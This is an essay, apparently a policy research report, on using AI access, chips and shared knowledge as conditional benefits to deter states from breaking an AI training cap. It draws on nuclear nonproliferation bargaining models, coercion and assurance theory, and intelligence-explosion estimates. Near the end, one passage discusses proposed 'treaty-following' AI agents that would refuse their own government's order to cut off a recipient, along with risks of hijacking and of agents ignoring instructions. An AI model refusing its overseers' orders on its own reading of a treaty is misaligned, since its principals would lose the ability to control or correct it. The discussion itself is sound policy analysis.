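In Spaniel's model, the weaker state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't. A real programme takes years, and rivals can only estimate its progress. Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), which includes a chapter written with Muhammet Bas, models this uncertainty. The state seeking weapons must master two stages, such as enriching uranium and then making a bomb, and each takes an unpredictable amount of time. Its rival sees only occasional signs of whether the state is investing and which stage it has reached.

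Coe and Bas are more pessimistic than Spaniel about when a deal is possible. In their model, investing in a weapons programme costs nothing, so restraint saves nothing, and only war destroys value. If war would never happen without a deal, a deal creates no surplus to share. The rival might be able to make concessions large enough to stop the programme, and might prefer them to war, but it would do better to offer less and let the state build the weapons.

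When the rival knows that a programme has reached the second stage, and would go to war without a deal, an agreement can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *k* ≥ *λ* × *m*

Here *λ* is the chance that cheating produces a weapon in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches the cheating, *k* is the total cost of war to both sides, and *m* is how far a weapon would shift the balance of power. (Coe and Bas use different letters for the last two.) The rival can punish cheating only if it detects the cheating or the weapon appears, so the penalty is weighted by the chance that one of these happens. This condition resembles the compliance condition for AI benefits in structure, with war as the punishment instead of a cut-off of benefits.

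The range of shifts in the balance of power for which a deal can hold may be narrow. Suppose that *λ* is 0.2, each side loses 0.05 of the stakes per period in a war, and the rival has a 0.9 chance of winning. These values lie within the ranges that Coe and Bas consider plausible. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rival would go to war only if a weapon shifted the balance by at least about 0.18, so its threat isn't credible for smaller shifts. If monitoring catches half of all cheating, a deal holds for shifts of up to 0.30, beyond which cheating is too tempting. If monitoring catches only a tenth of cheating, the upper limit falls to 0.14, which is below the lower limit, so no deal can hold.

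Better monitoring always makes such a deal easier to enforce, but its effect without a deal is less certain. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, find that a state will watch a rival's programme and attack only when a weapon seems imminent. A modest improvement in intelligence about the programme can then encourage proliferation. Coe's simulations suggest that this happens because the observer waits longer, hoping for another report, and sometimes waits too long. Investing in ways to verify AI training would probably be safest alongside an agreement that used the results.

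Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, expect most deals to come either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Sanctions may be the only threat behind an early deal. A late deal has the threat of immediate conflict behind it, but it also has to be more generous, because the state is giving up a weapon it nearly has.

The two kinds of deal interfere with each other. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early offer and continue its programme until the better one comes. The threat behind the early deal also becomes less believable, because the state knows from the beginning that when the time comes to attack, its rival can offer a late deal that both sides prefer to war. Coe suggests that some governments may pursue nuclear weapons mainly in the hope of a larger "bribe".

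Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes supports their predictions. This evidence is useful but not strong, because there have been few such programmes. Coe warned in 2012 that luck affects the outcomes so much that we can learn only a limited amount from the record about the other causes.

The threat of losing AI benefits looks most like the threat behind an early deal. It seems better suited to a country that has some chips and engineers but is years from the frontier than to one that could pass the cap within months. A country that close to the cap would want more, and a cut-off alone would probably not deter it. If providers were known to offer such countries more, countries further behind would have a reason to catch up before signing.

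### Why most states have to comply willingly

The discussion so far has considered a single recipient of benefits, but an AI agreement would need restraint from every country capable of a breakout, and forcing them all would take a lot of resources. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) studies how the NPT dealt with this problem. Two common views of the treaty are that it is a grand bargain, which states join because they gain from it, and that it is a cartel, in which the nuclear powers keep everyone else out.

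Coe and Vaynman argue that the nuclear nonproliferation regime needed both willing compliance and coercion. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to coerce them. The superpowers could do this only because there were so few states to coerce.

Willing compliance also depended on coercion. According to the historian Hal Brands, writing in the review collection *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), states held back partly because they expected the great powers to stop their neighbours too. If the great powers had stopped trying, some of the willing states might have changed their minds, which would have made enforcement even harder.

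A conditional benefit could be worth offering even if it would never deter the most determined states. Suppose that 20 countries could attempt a breakout and a coalition can coerce only three of them. If the benefit persuades 17 to comply, the coalition can enforce the agreement by coercing the other three. If it persuades only 12, eight remain, and the coalition can't credibly threaten any of them with serious consequences.

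Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents on the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They infer that the regime greatly reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. They attribute the superpowers' cooperation to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, accepts that the superpowers cooperated but doubts this explanation. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that both powers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other.

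For AI, the two leading powers have to cooperate, whatever their reasons. Julia Macdonald, in the same collection, asks whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and notes that enforcement is increasingly expensive for one superpower acting alone. With AI benefits, there is a worse problem than expense, because a Chinese model nearly as good as the American one would raise *s* almost to *b*. The Soviet Union could undermine American sanctions in a similar way, which is one reason Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers had to collude.

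### Does paying for restraint reward threats?

Paying states not to build gives them a reason to look as if they might build. In Spaniel's model, the weaker state gets 50 instead of 30 because it could build weapons, even though it doesn't build any. If other states notice, they may start programmes in order to be paid to stop.

During the Cold War, American allies used the possibility that they might seek nuclear weapons as a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes how Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa by suggesting that a satisfied Japan would be less likely to want nuclear weapons. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that more states would "exploit their threshold positions". In the forty years that followed, six governments warned Washington that they might seek nuclear weapons unless it gave them what they wanted: Egypt, Iran, Libya, North Korea,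 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

Two of these six, Pakistan and North Korea, later built weapons. The others are not known to have done so, but this doesn't prove that benefits worked, since war, sanctions and technical failure also held some of them back. Still, the list shows that governments do what the objection describes.

Spaniel's model offers a partial reply. The provider gives benefits only when the threat to build superintelligence is believable, and it gives up less than it would lose if the state built it. A country with no chips and few engineers therefore can't extract much by announcing a national superintelligence programme. On this view, the provider gives benefits because the recipient is capable of building, and refusing to give them would not remove that capability. The reply is weaker over a longer period, because a country can buy chips and train engineers to make its threat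 believable.

Coe answers that the provider has a reputation to protect. If it gives in to one state that cheats, others will expect the same treatment, so it may accept a damaging confrontation now to preserve its deals elsewhere. This works only if the provider cares more about its other deals than about the immediate danger. A provider that shared Scher and colleagues' view of superintelligence would find that hard. A single successful breakout could leave it with no other deals to protect, so it would be tempted to concede whatever the state demanded.

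It might be safer to offer the benefit to every state on the same terms before anyone makes a threat. Belfield's chip-import rule does roughly this, since any country that complies with the safeguards may buy chips, however close it is to the frontier. A government then gains nothing by looking dangerous. The provider would also give the benefit to many states that never intended to build advanced AI, but this wouldn't be wasteful if it wants to spread AI's gains anyway.

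If Bas and Coe are right, an offer large enough for most countries would be too small for the few already close to the cap. The provider could raise the offer for everyone, at great expense, or offer only the advanced countries more, which would again reward others for catching up. It could also keep the offer equal and rely on stronger threats against the advanced countries, as long as there were few enough of them to coerce.

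## Why would a recipient trust a benefit that can be taken away?

A provider that can switch off a benefit overnight has a strong threat against cheating. But it could also cut off a recipient that has kept its word, so its promise to continue the benefit is weak. The recipient needs *assurance*, a believable promise that a state that complies will keep the benefit and not be punished.

In the earlier example, the benefit is worth 10 a year more to the recipient than its best alternative. If the recipient trusts the provider completely, the threat of a cut-off one year after it starts cheating deters any breakout worth up to about 457. If it sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the provider will permanently end the benefit even if the recipient complies, it has less to lose by cheating, and the limit falls to about 241. Halving the benefit's advantage over the alternative would lower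 the limit slightly less, from about 457 to 251.

A recipient might fear that once it depends on a benefit, the provider will demand more in return or take the benefit away. Both happened to the Kingdom of Hawaii after it signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876 and its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. The McKinley Tariff of 1890 then took away the planters' advantage in the American market and caused a depression on the islands. Many planters who had opposed annexation by the United States began to support it, because it would give them the subsidy that American growers received.

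### Why compliance may not prevent a cut-off

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that a threat works only together with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder must also convince him that he won't be shot if he stops. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that even a severe and believable threat can fail if the target expects to suffer whether or not it complies. The steps a state takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise less believable, a problem Pauly calls the *assurance dilemma*.

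Suppose a government thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of losing a benefit if it cheats and a 10 per cent chance if it complies. Complying lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. The provider then gives its legislature and two allies the power to stop the benefit as well. The government is now certain to lose the benefit if it cheats, but its chance of losing it if it complies rises to 50 per cent. Complying now lowers the risk by only 50 points, so the provider has less leverage than before.

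Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) explains why states punish others that have met their demands. Some never meant to stop punishing the rival. They may want to weaken it whatever it does, or use negotiations as cover while they prepare an attack.

When a state uses the same punishment to back several demands, its target may expect to be punished even after meeting one of them. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave way on nuclear weapons. An AI provider would create the same problem if it used access to its models as leverage over trade or human rights as well as AI restraint.

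A government may also lose control of the decision to withdraw a benefit. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Pauly calls legislatures, allies or other states "spoilers" if they want more from the target than the negotiator does and can punish it themselves. A recipient of American AI services would have to consider what Congress, the next president and perhaps the company that runs the servers might do.

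Finally, a concession can reveal something that makes the other side angrier or more suspicious. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War but admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. Over the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". A country that had once run a secret training project might hesitate to declare it for similar reasons.

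Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear weapons programme with threats of sanctions or force, and finds that the target made some concession in 15 of them. By comparison, stronger states have succeeded in about 36 per cent of attempts to compel weaker ones on any issue. His count is generous, because it includes concessions that later lapsed, such as North Korea's between 1994 and 2003. He bases his theory on recordings, archives and interviews on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran rather than on the success rate. In those cases, he finds that concessions tended to follow a stronger assurance more closely than a stronger threat.

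The book includes a partial counterexample to this. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly argues that a government will accept a greater risk of betrayal to avoid a worse punishment. Losing AI services is much milder than being invaded, so a provider would presumably need to make a more convincing promise.

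Pauly's theory is about threats of pain, and he treats benefits as a separate tool. In some ways, a provider of AI benefits is better placed than a state imposing sanctions. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's concluding chapter, suggests that sanctions relief is especially hard to promise because sanctions are already in force during the talks and someone has to act to lift them. A provider that is already supplying AI benefits only has to continue supplying them.

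Punishing another state usually harms the punisher too, which gives it a reason to stop once the target has complied. But withdrawing a free benefit saves the provider money, so it has a reason to do so even if the recipient complies. A recipient should therefore trust a service it pays for more than a free one, because the provider's firms would lose a customer by withdrawing it. That loss would also make the provider slower to cut off a recipient that broke the agreement.

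### Why stronger providers are harder to trust

The states with the most AI to offer are also among the most powerful, which makes their promises harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its assurances. A powerful state is more likely to win a future conflict, so it can more easily make further demands. Its target may refuse the present demand because it expects more to follow. More power can therefore make coercion more or less likely to succeed.

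They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 American citizens. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to harass American forces if Washington refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. They also read that China had settled an island dispute with Vietnam in 2020 and, depending on the version, had since kept to the settlement or pressed Vietnam for more.

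Respondents found a stronger China's threats more believable and its promises less believable. They trusted its promises more if it had left Vietnam alone. They were also more willing to accept its demand when both the threat and the promise were believable. Cebul and colleagues conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint and argue that a state can build one without weakening its threats.

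The survey supports the reasoning but doesn't measure how a small state would judge an AI provider. The respondents were members of the public in a superpower, reacting to a rival they already knew. Cebul and colleagues reply that officials think further ahead than the public, so officials should be at least as alert to a broken promise.

No provider has built a reputation for keeping an AI bargain like this, so recipients would judge a provider by its record in other areas. They would remember that the United States helped to topple Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and that it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. But Iran agreed to that deal four years after the Libyan government fell, so a poor reputation doesn't rule out an agreement.

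### A bargain the recipient can enforce

A recipient wouldn't need to trust the provider's character if the provider would lose by withdrawing the benefit. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement that can work this way. The paper is a preliminary draft published by GovAI, so its results may change.

Two states, a leader and a laggard, each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in units. The gap is how many more units the leader has. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing one new unit. It can also cause an accident that harms both states. The state that is ahead then decides how much of its knowledge to share.

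Ordinary discoveries are useful in themselves. If both states have made a discovery, they split its value, and if only the leader has, the leader gets all of it. Each discovery at the frontier also has some chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a gain every period and the loser takes a loss.

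Under the agreement, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the agreement ends permanently. The leader may keep only the final discovery, which produces transformative AI.

The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one is trying out new technology.

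In one worked example, research succeeds with a probability of 0.4 per period, and each discovery has a one in ten chance of producing transformative AI. If only the leader does research, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average. The winner of the race gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. With Stafford and Trager's discount factor of 0.95, that difference of 5 a period is worth 100 in total when the race ends. An ordinary unit is worth 0.9 a period, so the leader gives up 0.45 a period by sharing one.

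| Gap | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To race | To share | Race |
| 2 | To accept the agreement | To share | Agreement |
| 3 or more | To accept the agreement | To keep its discoveries | Race |

The agreement holds only at a gap of 2, where each side has enough to fear from the other. At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win that it isn't worth making concessions to avoid a race.

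Lower stakes make the agreement less reliable. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the agreement at any gap, but the leader defects at every gap. The difference between winning and losing is now worth 40 instead of 100, and the leader would rather race than share what it knows. In this case, a recipient is less safe with a provider that sees little danger in a race.

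The gap doesn't always have to be in a middle range. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far behind gives up research even without an agreement. If accidents are frequent or damaging, the leader may go on sharing with a distant laggard just to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race. Stafford and Trager derive the conditions for the middle range partly from numerical calculations rather than a full proof.

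They see the same pattern in the negotiation of the NPT. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building one within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers added guarantees on peaceful nuclear technology. On this reading, the objectors got better terms because they were close enough to building a bomb to have bargaining power. This fits the model, although the superpowers also offered some states protection, which the model leaves out.

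The agreement has serious weaknesses when applied to AI. It restrains only the laggard, which has to accept that the leader will reach transformative AI first and that the sharing will then stop. The threatened punishment may not be believable, since after a breach both states could be better off negotiating a new agreement than racing forever. The leader must also have something to share that the laggard can't get elsewhere. If open models contain most of what the leader knew six months ago, older discoveries are worth little to the laggard.

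### Why payments can unravel

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to do research. The leader would then keep all its discoveries to itself, so the gap between them would widen over time. Stafford and Trager find that this widening gap can destroy the agreement.

Suppose the laggard would choose not to race, even without the benefit, once it was six units behind. The leader would then withdraw the benefit, since doing so wouldn't start a race. A laggard that is five units behind expects this and would rather start racing while it still has some chance of winning. The leader expects the laggard to do so and withdraws the benefit at a gap of four. The laggard expects that too, and the same reasoning continues back to the beginning, so neither side agrees to the deal.

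Sharing knowledge gives the laggard a reason to trust that the benefit will continue, because the gap between it and the leader stays the same. The laggard can return to the race as easily in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to keep sharing.

Payments can work when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect to be paid for long enough that it is content to wait. In some cases they work where sharing doesn't. Payments are most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Discoveries in AI research currently seem to come quickly, but people disagree strongly about how far off transformative AI is.

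A lump sum paid in advance wouldn't work either, since the laggard could spend it on research. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention another form of compensation, which is to let the laggard use the technology through an interface without learning how it works. They don't model this separately, but hosted access would probably fail for the same reason as payments, since it also lets the gap in knowledge grow. Hosted access is among the easiest benefits to withdraw, and it does little to preserve the recipient's ability to respond if the provider withdraws it unfairly.

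Sharing knowledge also helps a recipient that decides to break out. Suppose it removed all fear of an undeserved cut-off but reduced the time needed for a breakout from three years to two. The threat of withdrawal would then deter breakouts with gains of up to about 412, compared with 241 when the recipient sees a 10 per cent yearly risk of an undeserved cut-off. If the knowledge also raised the chance of a successful breakout from 0.3 to 0.5, the limit would be only 247, which would remove almost all the advantage.

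### When each side can hide its research

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption for one state at a time.

In the first version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. If the research goes well, the laggard may reach transformative AI first. If it goes badly, the laggard still receives the leader's older discoveries and falls no further behind. However, the laggard can't openly use what it has found, and an accident would expose the research and end the agreement. For some parameter values, the temptation to cheat is too great, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, the laggard doesn't cheat even though the leader has no inspectors, for instance when transformative AI is probably many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging.

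In the other extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it cannot tell whether the leader is holding something back. The leader therefore shares one unit at fixed intervals, whether or not it has discovered anything. This can still work if discoveries are neither too likely nor too unlikely, their value is moderate, and each has only a small chance of producing transformative AI.

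The agreement can also collapse through bad luck. If the leader makes no discoveries for a long time, it eventually has nothing to share that the laggard doesn't already know. The laggard can't tell this from a broken promise, so the race resumes.

Rival governments can usually both hide their research at the same time, but neither extension allows for this. The risk of an accident also helps to deter secret research in the first extension. Stafford and Trager argue that for some parameter values the laggard would hold back even if nobody could catch it, because it receives the leader's discoveries anyway and saves the cost of research. But a state would be more tempted to cheat if it could train a model in a well-guarded data centre without a visible accident, so a real agreement would probably need inspections.

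### How to make the promise more believable, and what it costs

A provider can give up some control over the benefit to reassure the recipient. This usually makes the agreement more attractive, but it can also make cheating safer. The table again uses invented numbers, and starts with a 10 per cent risk each year that the recipient is permanently cut off without deserving it. The middle column shows how much the recipient expects the benefit to be worth over time if it complies.

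| Arrangement | Expected value to a complying recipient | Largest gain from breakout that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust in the provider | 100 | 457 |
| A 10 per cent yearly risk and no remedy | 53 | 241 |
| The provider pays half the benefit's value in advance | 76 | 143 |
| Two years' notice of any cut-off | 62 | 204 |
| Two years' notice unless the recipient has cheated | 62 | 282 |
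| A second supplier that also cuts off a cheat | 68 | 313 |
| A second supplier that doesn't | 68 | 118 |
| A penalty that halves the risk of an undeserved cut-off | 69 | 315 |
| The same penalty, but the provider ignores one breach in four | 69 | 248 |

**Payment in advance** adds more to the expected value than any other remedy in the table, but it gives up much of the provider's leverage. The recipient keeps the money whatever it does next, so only the remaining half gives it a reason to comply. An advance might still make sense to get a hesitant country to sign, particularly if it covers upfront costs such as moving the country's chips to monitored sites. Paying for one year at a time would expose each side to less risk.

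**Stocks** that the recipient holds, such as spare chips or a reserve fund, have much the same effect as an advance. A third party could hold them instead and release them only if the recipient complied. In August 2023, for example, the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in return for the release of five American detainees. Qatar would hold the money and oversee its release.

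Iran freed the detainees in September, and the money reached Qatar. Iran had not used any of it when Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel in October. Washington then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. Iran had released the detainees as agreed, but lost access to the money because of a different dispute.

A third party therefore helps only if it can resist pressure from the provider. For instance, it could hold a copy of a model's weights and release them to the recipient if the provider stopped the service without proof of a breach. But a third party independent enough to refuse an unfair cut-off could also refuse a justified one. And if it released the weights by mistake, nobody could get them back.

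**A minimum notice period** gives a recipient time to find another supplier or restart its own research. The reassurance lasts only if the notice is long enough for the recipient to become a serious competitor again. If two years' notice applied to every cut-off, a state that cheats would keep the benefit for those two years, possibly long enough to finish a forbidden training run. The provider could avoid this by giving notice only when it withdraws for reasons of its own and suspending the benefit at once after a proven breach. The recipient's protection would then depend on who decides what counts as proof.

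**Several suppliers** reduce the risk of an undeserved cut-off only if each can provide the benefit alone. The table assumes two equally good services, each with an independent 10 per cent risk. If both suppliers punish cheating, the recipient is safer and the threat is stronger. If only one does, the threat loses about half its force. A provider should therefore want other suppliers to join the agreement and follow a common rule on when to cut off a recipient.

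With chips, involving more countries can instead make the benefit less secure. If making them requires parts or equipment from three countries, any one of the three can stop the supply. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the recipient has a 27 per cent chance of losing its supply of new chips that year.

**Penalties on the provider** could be a deposit held in another country, which the recipient would receive after an undeserved cut-off. The table shows that these penalties work well as long as the provider still acts against real breaches. But evidence of secret AI training is likely to be incomplete, and a government that could lose its deposit might wait for better proof. If it let one breach in four pass, the penalty would add almost nothing to deterrence. A leading state might also refuse to pay, since no court could easily force it to.

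Domestic politics could provide a milder penalty. In a model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, public promises help because leaders lose support at home for breaking them. Cebul and colleagues, who describe the model, doubt that this penalty is dependable. Voters might even approve of cutting off an unpopular foreign government.

Pauly's own remedies leave the provider in control of the benefit. The provider could link each benefit to a single demand. For example, it could state that access to its models depends only on the cap on AI training, but it would then have to give up using that access as leverage in other disputes. It could also bring the legislature or allies into the agreement, or keep them out of the decision. Finally, it could tell the recipient what it already knows about past violations, so that the recipient has less to fear from admitting them, but this might expose the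 provider's intelligence sources and show a dishonest recipient what is still secret.

**AI agents that follow a treaty** might one day make promises harder to break. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out tasks on their own and obey their government's instructions except where these would violate a chosen treaty. It notes that states behind in AI may expect the leading state to abandon its promises as its advantage grows, and suggests that such agents could make commitments to share benefits almost irrevocable. For example, agents running the data centres that serve a recipient might refuse an order to cut it off unless there was a valid finding that it had breached the agreement.

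No treaty could yet rely on such agents. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses the risks that attackers could hijack AI agents or that agents might ignore their instructions, and acknowledges that technical, legal and political problems remain. It argues that international law should treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user could simply shut down an agent whose commitment had become inconvenient. A government that controlled the building could also cut the power or move the work to ordinary software.

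If the provider couldn't overrule its agents, it would be unable to stop supplying a recipient in an emergency the treaty hadn't foreseen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that the ability to make firm commitments is "dual-use". The same technology could commit a provider to an automatic cut-off, which would make its threat more certain but could punish a complying state over a false alarm.

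## Can losing benefits deter a state that expects a decisive advantage?

In most of the examples so far, a state gained a few hundred from a successful breakout, while the benefit was worth 10 a year. A government might expect to gain far more. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, and a state that expected one might not give up the attempt for any ordinary benefit. Whether AI could give a state such a lead depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research.

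### Why a small lead might become decisive

AI systems already write much of the code that goes into their successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how this could become a feedback loop in which better systems do more of the research, producing still better systems. Such an "intelligence explosion" would compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

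The loop accelerates progress only if the gains from AI's research outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at that level after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

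Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If progress were ten times faster, seven months would bring as much progress as nearly six years at today's pace. China might go through the same acceleration seven months later, but the United States could have used its lead by then. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

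### Why others doubt it

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research seems too weak at present to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for that to happen. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent.

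This figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models, 16 points apart, released before and after coding agents became widespread. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, but also that each new point is adding more than the last.

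The two papers are compatible, because the estimates of *r* apply after full automation and the 9 per cent applies to research that people still direct. The disagreement is over the period in between. Computing power for experiments could run short, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the time taken to complete the loop has a pivotal effect. Ord also shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

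Faster AI research might not bring much power either. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that computers can check easily, such as software and mathematics. New weapons would still need physical experiments and supply chains. Cyberattacks are mostly software, so these limits would constrain them less. Rivals could also copy the leader's advances before it had used them.

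A lead might be decisive only if its holder acts quickly. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, discuss how a state could lock in an advantage that would otherwise be temporary. They suggest that the United States could have tried this while it alone had nuclear weapons, and warn that the first state with transformative AI may show less restraint than the United States did.

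A provider has to deter governments that hold either view. According to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast the intelligence explosion for 2027 in the title of an update published in November 2026. A government could doubt this forecast and still find a breakout tempting. If it valued a decisive advantage at 100,000 but gave a successful breakout only a one in ten chance of bringing one, the expected value of that breakout would still be 10,000.

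### What a larger prize does to the bargain

The table applies the earlier condition for compliance to larger values of the prize *W*, again with a discount factor of 0.9, a cut-off after one year, success after three, and an attempt that costs 10. It shows how far the benefit's yearly value must exceed that of the outside option to deter a breakout. The last column assumes that a state has no use for the benefit once it succeeds.

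| Prize *W* | Chance of success *q* | Yearly advantage needed | If a winner no longer needs the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 23 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 242 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 120 | 137 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 23 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 242 | 248 |

When the prize grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the benefit needed to deter the recipient grows from 23 to 242 a year. Cutting the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.03 brings it back to 23, even with the larger prize. A large enough benefit could deter a state from pursuing any finite prize, but a provider would soon run out of things to offer. Making success unlikely seems much more practical, provided that the controls work and the recipient believes they do. If the true chance were 0.03 but the recipient's leaders thought it was 0.2, the benefit would have to be 161 a year. To convince them, the provider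 might have to show them how good its monitoring was, which would help them evade it.

The chance of success also won't stay low without further restrictions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a forbidden training run that needs 27,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years, and a hidden site for 1,000 chips is much easier to build. Another estimate is that the efficiency of small-scale training improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year, in which case the run would still need 8,000 chips. These improvements are presumably why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as training, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Those checks would probably miss more violations than counting chips does.

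### Why a winner may not miss the benefit

A state with the most powerful AI in the world would hardly need access to someone else's model. Losing access would therefore hurt a state during its attempt to gain a decisive advantage, but afterwards only if the attempt failed. As the table shows, this raises the benefit needed to deter an attempt from 242 to 320 when the prize is 10,000 and the chance of success is 0.3. The effect is greatest for the attempts most likely to succeed. With a prize of 1,000 and a 0.8 chance of success, the benefit needed rises from 64 to 181. When success is very unlikely, it hardly changes.

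Other penalties have the same weakness. Finke expects reputation to be the great powers' main reason to comply. A good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, but Finke considers this uncertain. A state that had won a decisive advantage and could make everything it wanted would have little reason to worry about its reputation with former partners.

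### Racing because a rival might win

A state may also attempt a breakout because it fears losing. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as its standard example. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The work went ahead partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

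Suppose a state thinks that if it complies, a rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning the AI race, a loss the state values at 5,000. A successful breakout would prevent that loss, so it is worth an extra 1,000 to the state. If the prize was already 1,000, it doubles, and the annual benefit needed to deter a breakout rises from 23 to 47. If inspections convinced the state that the rival's chance was only 2 per cent, the benefit needed would fall to 26. Evidence that rivals are also holding back can therefore greatly reduce the benefit needed.

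This is a particular problem if the rival provides the benefits. Having an American company run its hospitals' software won't reassure a recipient that fears American dominance. The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this better than a one-sided offer would, because the United States and China would cap their own training too. But some countries would still be outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

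Finke thinks members would want to be able to leave if an outsider was about to overtake them, and recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long. This would reassure members that they couldn't be trapped, but it would let a state planning a breakout leave much sooner than it could under the twelve months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

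Benefits could reduce a state's fear of losing the race if they made losing less harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model includes a measure of *enmity*, which is how much worse it is for a state if its rival succeeds than if it succeeds itself. In the simplest version of the model, halving enmity doubles the level of safety each state chooses, up to a maximum. A promise to share the gains of advanced AI with every state would reduce enmity, but the winner would have to keep that promise when it least needed anyone's cooperation.

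### When benefits make a breakout easier

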